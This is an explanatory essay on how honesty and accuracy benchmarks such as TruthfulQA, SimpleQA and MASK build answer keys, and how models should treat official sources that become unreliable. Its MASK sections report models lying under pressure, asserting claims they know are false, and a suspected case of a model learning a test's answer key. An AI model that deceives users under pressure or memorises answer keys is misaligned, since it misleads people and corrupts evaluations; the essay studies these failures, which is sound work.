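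Her task was easy because court decisions are public and anyone can check whether a case exists. The sub-postmasters faced a similar presumption but couldn't get the evidence they needed. Probable Futures, an academic project on AI in law enforcement, argues that prosecutors and developers should have to prove that such software is reliable. In 2025 the Ministry of Justice began to reconsider the presumption about computers by asking lawyers and technical experts for their views in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*.

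A model could likewise trust a source until specific evidence counts against it. But the Post Office case suggests that when a source controls the information that would reveal its mistakes, a lack of proven errors is only weak evidence that it is right. A model should therefore by default trust a jobs figure that anyone can compare with tax records more than an accounting total that only its supplier can inspect.

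Citations are unusually easy to check. Hicks describes free tools from her organisation, the Free Law Project, for comparing AI's legal work with real court records, and a model could use them before it answers. But confirming that a case exists wouldn't have caught the worst mistakes in the CorMedix opinion, which misstated what the judges had decided in all three of the real cases it cited. The opinion also apparently gave the wrong court and year for one of them, which a simple check might have caught. To catch the misstatements, a model would have to read each decision, and it could still misread them. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article which found that legal research tools with retrieval gave false or unsupported answers 17 to 33 percent of the time, though newer tools may do better.

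Appeals depend on a record of what each finding relied on, which models mostly lack. When the Post Office's Horizon accounting system lost its credibility, lawyers could use old case files to identify the convictions that depended on it. A model can't do the same with what it learned in training, which usually comes without its sources. If the model searches, its developer could log the pages behind each answer and use the log to find answers affected by a discredited source. Courts also tell the people concerned when they change a ruling, but a chatbot won't notify someone who asked about a sub-postmistress in 2023 that Parliament has since cleared her.

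A model also can't order anyone to hand over documents. An AI agent could ask a company for its error logs, but the company could ignore the request, whereas a judge can punish a refusal. A model doesn't risk a fine or suspension for confirming a false citation, so someone else has to answer for its mistakes.

A model has an advantage over the courts because it doesn't need permission to reconsider a court's finding. Courts are reluctant to reopen settled cases, and several sub-postmasters had to ask the Court of Appeal (2021) to hear their appeals many years after the deadline. After the High Court's ruling in 2019, a model could have stopped stating that the sub-postmistress stole, although it would have had to keep reporting her conviction until Parliament quashed it.

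## The answer keys of honesty and accuracy tests

Suppose that in 2018 a researcher wrote a test question asking whether a certain sub-postmistress had stolen from the Post Office, and took the answer "yes" from her trial record. A model that replied in 2020 that her guilt was in serious doubt would have lost a mark, although its answer was better than the researcher's. The same can happen in any test that compares a model's answers with an answer key, the written record of what the testers count as true. The facts in that key mostly come from the same institutions that the models learn from.

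### TruthfulQA's 817 questions

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that some people would get wrong because of a common misconception. They also wrote the answer key, which gives each question a set of true answers, a set of false ones and a supporting source, such as a Wikipedia page. A claim counted as true only if it was literally true of the real world, so the statement that Libras have friendly personalities counted as false.

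Two outside researchers then tested the key. One looked at a true and a false answer to each of 100 questions and disagreed with the key on 7 questions. The other answered 250 questions with access to the web, and Lin and colleagues marked 6 percent of those answers false. The team suspected that the outsiders had made some mistakes because they were rushing, in which case fewer entries were in dispute.

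The second outsider's results also served as the human score, 94 percent. The best model at the time, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58 percent of questions. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, probably because they had learned people's misconceptions more thoroughly. Models have since improved so much that TruthfulQA no longer separates the leading ones, according to *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025).

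Most misconceptions about mirrors and knuckles will stay false. But the answer to one question, about which relatives a person may not marry in California, is a constituted fact, set by state law. If the state changed that law, the answer key could become wrong overnight and would stay wrong until someone edited it.

### SimpleQA and its corrected version

OpenAI's SimpleQA has 4,326 short questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe how they built the answer key in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. One annotator wrote a question and its answer, with a link to a supporting page. A second annotator answered the question without seeing the first answer. The team kept the question only if the answers matched and the annotators had used at least two different websites between them. They also rejected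 questions whose answers might change over time.

A third annotator then answered 1,000 of the questions. After setting aside marking errors and the annotator's own mistakes, the team found problems with 28 questions and estimated that about 3 percent of the test was faulty. Some questions had two right answers. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for example, appeared at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. On other questions, reputable sources disagreed, as History.com and Wikipedia do about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve.

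This check could find only mistakes that led the annotators to different answers. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions, or 81 percent. If Wikipedia had a date wrong and another website had copied it, all three annotators could have agreed on the wrong date.

The team's method of choosing difficult questions probably also let in more faulty entries. Annotators kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models seemed wrong, and a correct answer seems wrong when the key is mistaken. Suppose annotators draft 10,000 questions and get 1 percent of the answers wrong, while a model answers 70 percent of the sound questions correctly and never repeats an annotator's mistake. The model's answers will seem wrong on 2,970 of the 9,900 sound questions and on all 100 faulty ones. If the annotators keep only those questions, the faulty share rises from 1 percent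 to 3.3 percent.

Haas and colleagues at Google cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. They removed many near-duplicates, including most of the 119 questions about when towns in Colombia were founded. They dropped another 809 questions because the publishers of the source pages restrict how AI companies use their sites. A publisher that blocks AI companies can therefore affect what a test covers as well as what models learn.

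The team next looked for conflicting sources, using the original links and several models with web search. Of the 1,218 questions left at that stage, they removed 145, about 12 percent, because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. That is four times OpenAI's estimate that 3 percent of questions were faulty. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since Haas and colleagues had already selected for difficulty and a key can be right even when sources conflict, but OpenAI's estimate still looks low.

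For questions with numerical answers, they also replaced exact figures with ranges. The correct answer for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019, originally 8,282, is now any number from 8,199 to 8,365. This change raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same 1,073 questions from 56.5 to 58.4, although the model's knowledge had not changed.

Gemini 2.5 Pro led the finished test in September 2025 with a score of 55.6. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 54.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are for models answering from memory. Models with web search get nearly everything right, but they may be reading the same pages that the annotators used.

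*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes another Google test that openly relies on Wikipedia. In its memory section, a Wikipedia article must support every answer, because the section measures how well a model recalls what it probably saw in training. An error in Wikipedia does little harm to that measurement, since a model that repeats the error has still recalled its training data. The error matters only if someone presents the result as a measure of truthfulness.

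### Audits that use a fact-checker's verdicts

NPR's test of chatbots used NewsGuard's fact checks as its answer key. Because the test covered only 15 stories, one mistaken verdict would affect 2 of the 30 questions and lower a perfectly truthful chatbot's score by about 7 percentage points.

Fact-checkers also have more room for judgement than someone who looks up a date. For example, their verdict on the CDC's statement that studies have not ruled out a link between vaccines and autism would depend on whether they read it strictly or in its everyday sense. PolitiFact's six categories require even finer judgements, and a model can lose marks for picking a category next to the one PolitiFact chose.

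Chatbots that rely on fact-checking sites will also tend to agree with the answer key even where the fact-checker is wrong. A chatbot that used NewsGuard's data on false claims, which the company sells to AI developers, would have much of the key in advance.

### What a faulty key does to the score

Suppose that a share *e* of the entries in a key are wrong. A model gives the answer in the key for a share *a* of the sound entries, and matches a share *c* of the wrong ones. The sound entries make up 1 − *e* of the test and contribute *a* × (1 − *e*) to the model's score. The wrong ones contribute *e* × *c*, so:

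expected score = *a*(1 − *e*) + *ec*

With 30 wrong entries in a key of 1,000, *e* is 0.03.

| Model | *a* | *c* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows every answer and never repeats the key's mistakes | 100% | 0% | 97.0% |
| Knows every sound answer but shares the key's source | 100% | 100% | 100.0% |
| Gets 3 percent of the sound questions wrong and shares the source | 97% | 100% | 97.1% |

The model in the last row is wrong about 59 of the 1,000 facts, yet it scores slightly higher than a model that is wrong about none. This rarely matters at lower scores. If a model correctly answers 72 percent of the questions whose answers in the key are right, it will score between 70 and 73 percent however it answers the questions whose answers in the key are wrong. That range is too small to hide an improvement like Gemini's.

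When scores are very high, the formula can help identify a model that has learned the key's mistakes. No model can score above 97 percent on this test without matching some wrong entries, and one that scores 99 percent must match at least two-thirds of them. Real keys are less clear-cut, because many faulty entries are for questions with two defensible answers. A truthful model might match half of those by luck and score 98.5 percent.

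Models can also learn the answer key directly if test questions get into their training data. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a page on the research group's own runs of the test, lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct as a suspected case. Both *a* and *c* could be close to 100 percent for such a model, even if it knew little else.

### Do honesty tests assume a fixed truth?

These problems suggest an objection to honesty tests in general:

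1. Honesty tests mark a model's answers against a key.
2. The key records what certain sources had published when the testers wrote it.
3. Sources make mistakes and the world changes, so part of the key is false or will become false.
4. On that part, a truthful model loses marks and a model that repeats the old record gains them.
5. Honesty tests therefore partly reward agreement with a record instead of honesty.

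Most of this is right for tests of accuracy. The keys of TruthfulQA and SimpleQA do depend on published sources, some of their entries are doubtful, and the formula gives the marks a truthful model loses. Test writers can largely keep a key from going out of date by asking only about facts that never change, but then they leave out many of the facts people most need. Whether a model knows the day a Carrie Underwood album went gold, one of SimpleQA's questions, reveals little about how it would handle a revised jobs figure or a rewritten page on vaccines.

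Problems arise when developers treat an accuracy test as an honesty test. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic, which in 2023 defined its honesty evaluations as checking for "accurate and factual information". Such a test rewards agreement with the record, and a model can score higher just by learning more.

MASK compares what a model says under pressure with what it says otherwise. The test has 1,500 examples, of which 500 are private. Each contains a statement that is either true or false, or one with a number to fill in, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers give the model a prompt that pressures it to say something false, for instance by asking for a press release for someone who would benefit. Separately, they ask about the same fact three times without pressure. For yes-or-no facts, they also ask two related questions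 to check whether the answers are consistent. Another AI model extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares the claims. If the claim under pressure differs from the one the model otherwise makes consistently, the researchers count it as a lie.

MASK judges honesty by comparing what a model says under pressure with its neutral answer, without checking either against the truth. A model might still believe the first official estimate of 139,000 new jobs for May 2025, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics has since cut to 13,000. If it gives 139,000 both in a neutral answer and in a press release for a politician who wants a higher figure, MASK counts it as honest. If an oven maker's prompt got the model that learned to bake cakes at 450°F to write 350°F, MASK would record a lie, although 350°F is correct.

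MASK includes an answer key, but only for a separate accuracy score. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the answers, and a person searched Google when the two models disagreed. If both had learned the same error from the same source, it wouldn't have prompted a search, though the lead researchers later reviewed nearly every example. An undetected error would lower the accuracy score of a model that had the right answer, but it wouldn't make the test count an honest answer as a lie.

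Ren and colleagues found that, among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to score higher on accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower on honesty (−0.60). If the honesty score measured only knowledge, it should have risen with accuracy.

### What MASK has to assume instead

MASK uses consistency as its working definition of belief and relies on a model's neutral answers to show what it believes. A model that gave the same false answer everywhere would therefore pass, whether or not it believed the answer. DeepSeek-R1 described China's government favourably in both Chinese and English, and if it made the same claims under pressure, MASK would count it as honest.

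The model's belief also has to stay the same between the two prompts. The researchers therefore left out pressure prompts with phrases like "new evidence suggests", which could give a model a good reason to change its mind. Keeping the belief constant would be harder in a system that searches the web. If the system found the CDC's current page on autism while responding to the pressure prompt but not while answering the neutral question, its statements might differ because it had seen different evidence. An unreliable source can affect MASK results in this way, even though a faulty answer key can't.

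For some MASK examples, the researchers put the relevant facts in the prompt and assume that the model accepts them, instead of asking what it believes. Such examples make up 27 percent of the private set, according to Scale Labs' *MASK*, the page with the public rankings. Sutradhar and Roger's experiment gives some reason for caution about this assumption, since their small model answered as if claims in its prompt were true even though it seemed to register them internally as false. However, those claims contradicted what the model had learned, which a product defect invented for a test usually doesn't.

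### When is a false statement a lie?

Someone who lies intends the listener to believe the statement. MASK's scenarios are designed to include this intention, but its scoring doesn't check for it in each response. An actor who says something false on stage isn't lying, and a model may similarly treat a prompt as a request to play a part.

xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* describes a version called MASK-Rectified, which doesn't count a response as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and is aware of it. Grok 4.5 was dishonest in 0.67 percent of cases on this version. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives 1.90 percent for the next model. By contrast, Ren and colleagues found that Grok 2 lied in 63 percent of cases on the original test.

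The company previously used the original test to set a safety limit. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, xAI's 2025 framework set a maximum dishonesty rate of 50 percent, and Grok Code Fast 1, released a week later, scored 71.9 percent. xAI explained that the model was for coding and wouldn't be widely used as a general assistant. For Grok 4.5, the company tracked the new figure as an indicator instead of a pass mark.

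Grok has probably become more honest as well, but we can't tell from these figures by how much, because xAI changed how it marks the answers. The change is reasonable in principle, since writing false lines for a fictional character isn't lying. But xAI decides which of its own model's answers are obviously role-play, and a false press release written as role-play can still mislead people who never see the prompt.

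Anthropic has encountered the same borderline cases. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its tests from earlier in 2026, reports a MASK honesty rate of 95.4 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Mythos 5.1 describes it as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew were false when it judged that the claims would do little harm.

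### Silence and missing beliefs

MASK's honesty score is the share of examples in which the model doesn't lie. A model therefore gets full credit for evading the question or for having no consistent belief to contradict. Scale Labs acknowledges that unclear beliefs raise the score, and reports that about 25 to 35 percent of responses involve evasion or a lack of belief. The highest score in its rankings is 96.28 percent.

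Ren and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied in 13.1 percent of examples and was clearly honest in 13.9 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6 percent and was clearly honest in 47.6 percent. The honesty score is 100 minus the percentage of lies, so Llama scores 86.9 and Claude 73.4. Llama scored higher mainly because it so often had no definite belief to contradict. Among the examples in which each model either lied or was clearly honest, Llama lied 49 percent of the time and Claude 36 percent.

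MASK also misses deception by omission. The LessWrong post *The MASK Benchmark* explains that the test marks lies of omission as evasion. So if a chatbot believed vaccines don't cause autism but gave a worried parent only the CDC's current position, MASK wouldn't count that as a lie.

The marking also contains some error. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4 percent of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, after removing the pressure, whether its earlier answers had been truthful. Its replies matched MASK's classifications in 83.6 percent of the cases that MASK had classed as honest or as lies. These results are good evidence that the test usually detects something like lying, but the test isn't accurate enough for a difference of one or two points between models to mean much.

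### Better keys

A date in the question helps when the answer changes over time. "Who was the US president in 1995?", an example from *The FACTS Leaderboard*, will always have the same answer. But one date isn't enough for a statistic that gets revised, such as the jobs figure for May 2025. The tester has to specify which published version of the figure to use, as well as the month.

Accepting a range of answers helps with small differences in measurement. SimpleQA Verified allows about 1 percent either way for medium-sized numbers and 5 percent for very large ones, but small counts must be exact. No sensible range would cover both 139,000 and 13,000 jobs, so in such cases the key could list each figure with its publication date and accept any figure the model dates correctly.

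Neither version of SimpleQA gives credit for reporting a disagreement between sources. Under SimpleQA Verified's rules, an answer with several candidates counts as not attempted unless it settles on one. The rule stops models from listing every possible guess, but a model that reported both dates for Nixon's retirement and named their sources would get no credit. Haas and colleagues avoid the problem by deleting questions whose sources can't be reconciled. A better test would keep some of these questions and give credit for identifying the conflict.

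Testers can also update the key. Wei and colleagues mention FreshQA, a test of fast-changing knowledge whose key has to be updated. Updating makes old and new scores hard to compare, unless the testers save the models' answers and mark them again against the new key. It can also make a key worse. If a test of medical knowledge had copied the CDC's website, its answer about vaccines and autism would have become less accurate in November 2025.

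### Credit for not answering

A model that detects a conflict among its sources may do best to say that it isn't sure, but the usual scoring methods do little to encourage this. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5 percent of the questions and got 54.1 percent of those right. GPT-4o attempted 97 percent and got 35.5 percent of those right. GPT-4o scored higher overall, 34.9 against 28.3, although it answered about 63 percent of all the questions wrongly, while Claude answered only 16 percent wrongly.

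Wei and colleagues suggest giving one point for a right answer, none for declining and −*p* for a wrong one. A model that thinks it has a probability *q* of being right can then expect this many points from answering:

expected points = *q* − *p*(1 − *q*)

If a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for no answer, and deducts *p* points for a wrong answer, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is greater than *p* / (1 + *p*). With a penalty of 9 points, it should answer only when it is more than 90 percent sure.

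A heavy penalty for wrong answers also magnifies the effect of mistakes in the key. If the penalty is 9 points and 3 percent of the entries are wrong, a model that knows every true answer will average 0.97 − 9 × 0.03, or 0.70 points per question, while a model that shares the key's mistakes will average 1. The truthful model can reduce its loss only by recognising the doubtful questions and declining to answer them.

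Epoch AI took the opposite approach in August 2026, and now tells models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. Before the change, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82 percent of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2 percent, so a comparison of their scores partly reflected how willing they were to guess. The new instruction gives a better measure of what models know, but not of how often they would tell an ordinary user something false. To show that, testers need to report wrong answers and refusals separately. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* does so for GPT-5 on one Google test. GPT-5 declined 13 percent of the questions and was right on 64.3 percent of those it attempted, or 55.7 percent of the total.

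### Naming the deciding source in advance

Forecasting contests handle disputes about the answer more strictly, by naming beforehand which source will decide each question and when. A question might ask what unemployment rate the Bureau of Labor Statistics will first report for a given month. If the source can't settle the question, the organisers cancel it, as they would have had to for October 2025, because the agency never collected that month's data. Forecasters also can't have memorised the answer, because it doesn't exist when they submit their forecasts.

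This makes the scoring fair, but it means the contest measures how well people predict what the source will report, even if the source is wrong. In Argentina in 2010, a contest that used the official inflation rate would have rewarded people for predicting the government's false figure rather than how fast prices would actually rise. Cancelling questions is also a problem, because it removes cases in which the source has failed, which would show how well a forecaster copes without it.

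Test writers could borrow the practice of naming a source without treating it as the truth. It is fair to ask what inflation rate Argentina's statistics institute reported in 2010, and the answer is stable. A separate question could ask how fast prices actually rose, with an answer key that draws on online prices and provincial indexes and allows for uncertainty. A model that gave the official figure for both would show that it couldn't distinguish reported inflation from actual inflation.

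### Who should judge an AI's statements?

Regulators couldn't rely only on a fixed list of questions, since people ask AI systems about far more than any test covers. *Truthful AI* (2021), by Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, proposes certification bodies to assess AI systems before release and adjudication bodies to rule on particular statements when somebody challenges them.

Under the paper's proposed standard, an AI should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Regulators could raise the standard as the technology improved. The paper prefers this standard to a requirement of honesty because a judge could apply it without knowing what an AI believes. A rule requiring only honesty would also give developers a reason to build systems that sincerely believed whatever was convenient.

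A standard of negligence works better than a fixed answer key when records change. Calling the sub-postmistress a thief was already false in 2010, but it would be plainly negligent only in 2026. An adjudicator would have to ask whether the statement was true and what evidence was available at the time.

But the adjudicator would also need sources, and could come under pressure to favour some of them. *Truthful AI* warns that political interests might capture such bodies and use them for censorship and propaganda. Argentina's government, for example, fined consultancies for publishing inflation estimates that were closer to the truth than its own. A captured adjudicator could have punished an AI company for repeating those estimates. An official certificate could make this worse, because people would be more likely to believe a certified system that repeated the government's line.

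One safeguard is to have several judging bodies, so that nobody can control AI speech by capturing one. Having more bodies makes it more likely that at least one is captured, though, and developers who can choose among them may pick the most lenient. An alternative is a decentralised system like Wikipedia, whose many scattered volunteers would be harder to pressure. But so much of the existing answer keys already comes from Wikipedia that using it as the judge would not uncover its own mistakes.

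NewsGuard, a private company, already does some of this judging, and people dispute its fitness for the job. Brendan Carr, the Republican chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has accused it of being part of a "censorship cartel" that works against conservative media. NewsGuard replies that it rates every outlet on the same nine published criteria, such as whether the outlet corrects its errors, and that many conservative outlets score well.

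That is a reasonable answer to the charge about rating outlets, but it doesn't settle whether NewsGuard's audits of chatbots are fair, which also depends on which false stories it includes. The NPR test covered only foreign propaganda, so a chatbot would not have been marked down for repeating a false claim by the American government. This narrow scope gives no reason to think that the 15 verdicts were wrong.

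Alyukov and colleagues complained that NewsGuard didn't publish all its prompts or its coding rules for an earlier audit. This complaint is easier to resolve than an accusation of political bias. If a rater publishes every question, answer and verdict, critics don't have to trust it. Someone who rejects two of the 15 verdicts can drop the four questions that depend on them and see whether the ranking of the chatbots changes.

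## What a model should do when a trusted source gets worse

A model should trust a source less when the source gets worse. To do that, it must at least be able to treat reliable and unreliable sources differently. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models and found that they barely distinguished between the two.

### How far a news outlet's word moves a model

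In a test called Learn2Discern, the researchers asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as Angola's teacher-to-pupil ratio in 1984. They then told it that a named news outlet had given a certain figure, and asked what its answer was now. They made up the outlet's figure by multiplying the true answer by a third, a half, one, two or three.

The 4,248 questions came from trivia collections, World Bank data, American opinion surveys and real internet searches. The team split the 132 outlets evenly between more and less reliable ones, at three levels of popularity. They measured reliability with a score that combines several existing ratings of news sites, which largely agree. They ran about 670,000 trials.

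A model with good judgement would change its answer more when a figure came from a more reliable outlet. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured this with a correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 means that reliability makes no difference. The 13 models scored between 0.019 and 0.06. This means that when two outlets gave the same wrong figure, the model changed its answer more for the more reliable one only 51 or 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

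Popularity had about twice as much influence as reliability, but both correlations were very small (0.07 and 0.03 overall). The researchers suspect that models have learned to treat a well-known name as a sign of trustworthiness.

They also tested whether models moved further for claims that would bring them closer to the truth. They defined a claim's improvement as:

improvement = |first answer − truth| − |claim − truth|

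Suppose a school system has 30 pupils per teacher and a model first answers 20. A claim of 30 has an improvement of 10, while a claim of 60 has an improvement of −20, so the model should move further for the claim of 30. GPT-5 did best on this measure, with a correlation of 0.22. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.25, so it tended to move further for the claims that made its answer worse. Across all models, a wrong first answer got closer to the truth in 21.3 percent of trials and further from it in 22.1 percent. In another 8.2 percent, the model gave up a right answer.

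Larger and newer models were better at recognising helpful claims and at keeping right answers (GPT-5 kept 92 percent of its correct answers when an outlet contradicted them), but they were no better at favouring reliable outlets. GPT-5 scored lower on this than the older GPT-4o. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model judge whether a claim is plausible, whereas judging an outlet takes specific knowledge that training may not supply or keep up to date. GPT-5 was the newest model tested. Models released in 2026 may do better, but these results give little reason to expect it.

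The models' first answers were 93 percent more accurate on questions about members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, than on questions about other countries. The models also used outside information best on the question sets where their first answers were most accurate. Web search may therefore help least on subjects where a model's first answers are least accurate.

### Instructions that helped

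Some simple instructions improved the results. In one version of the test, the models had to rate the outlet's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering, then give more weight to reliable outlets. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published scores, so the models had some information about the outlets. The correlation between an outlet's published reliability and how much it influenced the models rose, but only to 0.089, partly because the ratings were often wrong and partly because the models didn't follow them consistently.

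Models given another instruction, to treat the claim as evidence in a Bayesian calculation, favoured reliable outlets more, but they changed their answers too readily and abandoned right ones more often. Asking a model first to consider whether its original answer was correct helped it keep right answers.

Asking a model to rate its sources could backfire when a good source gets worse, because the model would rely on the reputation the source had in its training data. A model trained before the CDC rewrote its page on vaccines and autism would presumably rate the agency highly. An instruction to follow highly rated sources would then make the model rely more on the new text.

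### Reliable outlets that were wrong as often as the others

Ashkinaze and colleagues varied the accuracy of the claims independently of the outlets' reliability. An outlet with an excellent record was as likely as a fringe website to be credited with a figure the researchers had tripled, and about a fifth of the claims were true regardless of the outlet. A model that trusted better outlets more would have scored higher on source discernment without giving more accurate answers.

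The researchers deliberately removed the usual link between reputation and accuracy, to separate the influence of the source from that of the claim. The models had no way of knowing this, so it would still have been reasonable for them to favour good outlets. In a survey, 299 American chatbot users mostly agreed that models should do so. But the low scores don't show how many false answers this weakness causes in practice, where reliable outlets are right more often. A model might also have had a good reason to ignore a respected outlet if the figure attributed to it was absurd.

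Models might have discounted the claims because a user was only reporting what an outlet had said. To check this, the team told two of the models that a web search had confirmed the outlet's statement, and separately showed them the claim as a search result. Neither change made much difference.

No outlet got better or worse during the test, so it doesn't measure how models respond when a source gets worse. Another test could present the same outlet twice, the second time with a report that it had dismissed its fact-checkers, and measure how much less its figures influenced the model's answers. The outlet's figures should also become less accurate after the dismissals, so that a model that noticed the change would give more accurate answers.

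### What developers and the US government ask for

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, even where this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". Claude should disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and should not give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy, which they call "epistemic cowardice".

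If Claude finds signs of fraud during a task, for example, Anthropic wants it to lean strongly towards conventional behaviour, because it often lacks context, can't always verify what it reads and may be the target of deliberate deception. Anthropic doesn't apply this caution to Claude's beliefs, but the same limits affect how Claude judges a source. Somebody who wanted Claude to distrust an honest statistical agency could feed it false reports of political interference.

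OpenAI has placed more emphasis on sources. Under its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, a model answering a factual question should use evidence from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. Where there are several significant views, it should give each one attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how much evidence supports it. Acceptance and evidence usually agree, but they can diverge when a source gets worse. After the CDC changed its page, the view that vaccines might cause autism gained official acceptance with hardly any new evidence.

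OpenAI replaced that version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. One of the new version's five central values is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, which is closer to honesty than to truthfulness.

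*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model may take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively, and shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rulebook. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI still relies on principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic emphasises character. The 2025 wording is therefore still a useful guide to OpenAI's approach, although it is no longer in force.

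President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells US federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. A truth-seeking model must answer factual questions truthfully and put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first. It must also acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to write these principles into contracts. A supplier that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its system.

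On paper, this is close to what the developers already ask for. But the customer is the government, which also publishes some of the statements in dispute. A model that called the CDC's page misleading would arguably be putting scientific inquiry first, but an official could treat the same answer as political bias. The order gives suppliers a financial reason to avoid contradicting federal agencies, though it doesn't make the agencies' statements the measure of truth. A company also may not want to maintain separate models for the government and everyone else.

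A model handling a particular official statement still has to decide whether to defer to the official body, weigh the evidence independently, report who says what, or decline to answer.

### Deferring to the official body

Hardwig's account of expertise supports deference, because someone who lacks the evidence usually does better to rely on someone who has it. A model can't survey 600,000 workplaces, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics does so every month. When a model defers, users also know in advance which figure it will give, and nobody can talk it out of that figure with a clever argument. For constituted facts, such as the official vaccine schedule, deferring to the body that decides them is almost always right.

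Argentina's inflation figures show where deferring to official sources fails. A model that deferred to the national statistics institute would have understated inflation for years. Deference also doesn't settle which official body to follow, because some of Argentina's provincial statistics offices published much higher figures than the national institute.

If a model defers to official bodies except those that have lost their independence, it has to examine evidence about each body and compare its statements with other sources, so it is no longer simply deferring. Widespread deference would also give governments more reason to take control of these bodies, because changing one web page would change the answers of every model that deferred to it.

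### Weighing the evidence independently

A model that examines the evidence for itself can discover that an official body is wrong. The studies that found no link between vaccines and autism were still available after the CDC changed its page, and a model with web access can read them. This policy also best fits Anthropic's request for calibrated beliefs, because the model gives an official statement only as much weight as it deserves as evidence.

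The danger is that the model will be too confident in its own reading. Suppose that an expert body answers a share *b* of yes-or-no questions correctly, a model working alone answers a share *m* correctly, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the model is:

P(model right, given disagreement) = *m*(1 − *b*) / (*m*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *m*))

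If the experts are right 95 percent of the time and the model 90 percent, the model is right in only 32 percent of their disagreements. A model that always preferred its own view would be right 90 percent of the time, instead of the 95 percent it could reach by deferring. If political pressure reduces the experts' accuracy to 80 percent, the model is right in 69 percent of disagreements and should trust its own reading.

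Whether a model should defer to a source depends on which of them is more accurate on the subject, and the model may misjudge both its own accuracy and the source's. For example, ChatGPT was badly overconfident when it denied the capture of Venezuela's president without searching for recent news.

Independent judgement also fails when the model has no evidence of its own. If it doubts an official teacher-to-pupil ratio for Angola in 1984, it can't count the teachers itself. It can only guess, and Learn2Discern suggests that its guesses are worse for countries outside the OECD.

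### Reporting who says what

Attribution can keep an answer true even when the source turns out to be wrong. "A court found that she stole" was still true of the wrongly convicted sub-postmistress after "she stole" was shown to be false. Attribution also lets the user see where a claim came from and decide how much to trust it. This helps protect people's ability to reach their own conclusions, which Askell and colleagues want Claude to do.

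It also lets a model answer a narrow question without endorsing the source. Askell and colleagues give the example of explaining what a tarot card means, which isn't deceptive if the context makes clear that Claude isn't vouching for tarot. Similarly, a model can quote Argentina's official price index to a bondholder without vouching for its accuracy.

The policy fails when a list of opinions creates a false balance. If a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism, a chatbot might reply that the CDC says studies haven't ruled it out while the American Academy of Pediatrics says there is no link. Both statements are true, but the parent may conclude that scientists are evenly divided. Askell and colleagues count technically true statements and selective emphasis as deception when they create a false impression. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI also told models to avoid "false neutrality" where there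 is no valid opposing view.

Giving each view space in proportion to the evidence would help, but it requires the model to judge the evidence, which simply quoting each side was meant to avoid. Under its constitution, Claude should try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. To apply that rule, Claude has to decide whether a consensus exists, and an official body's change of position doesn't by itself end one.

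### Declining to answer

If a model doesn't answer, it can't repeat a false statement. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes, from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

On this ranking, a model whose only source has become unreliable may do best not to answer. That would be sensible for a rumour that appears on one anonymous website and that no reporter has investigated.

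Declining to answer the parent's question about vaccines is a poor choice. The model has good evidence from outside the CDC, and a hedged right answer ranks above no answer. A parent who gets no answer may search the web and find the CDC's page, with no explanation of how its wording changed. And if models declined whenever an official source contradicted the evidence, a government could stop them from answering questions on a subject just by publishing something false about it.

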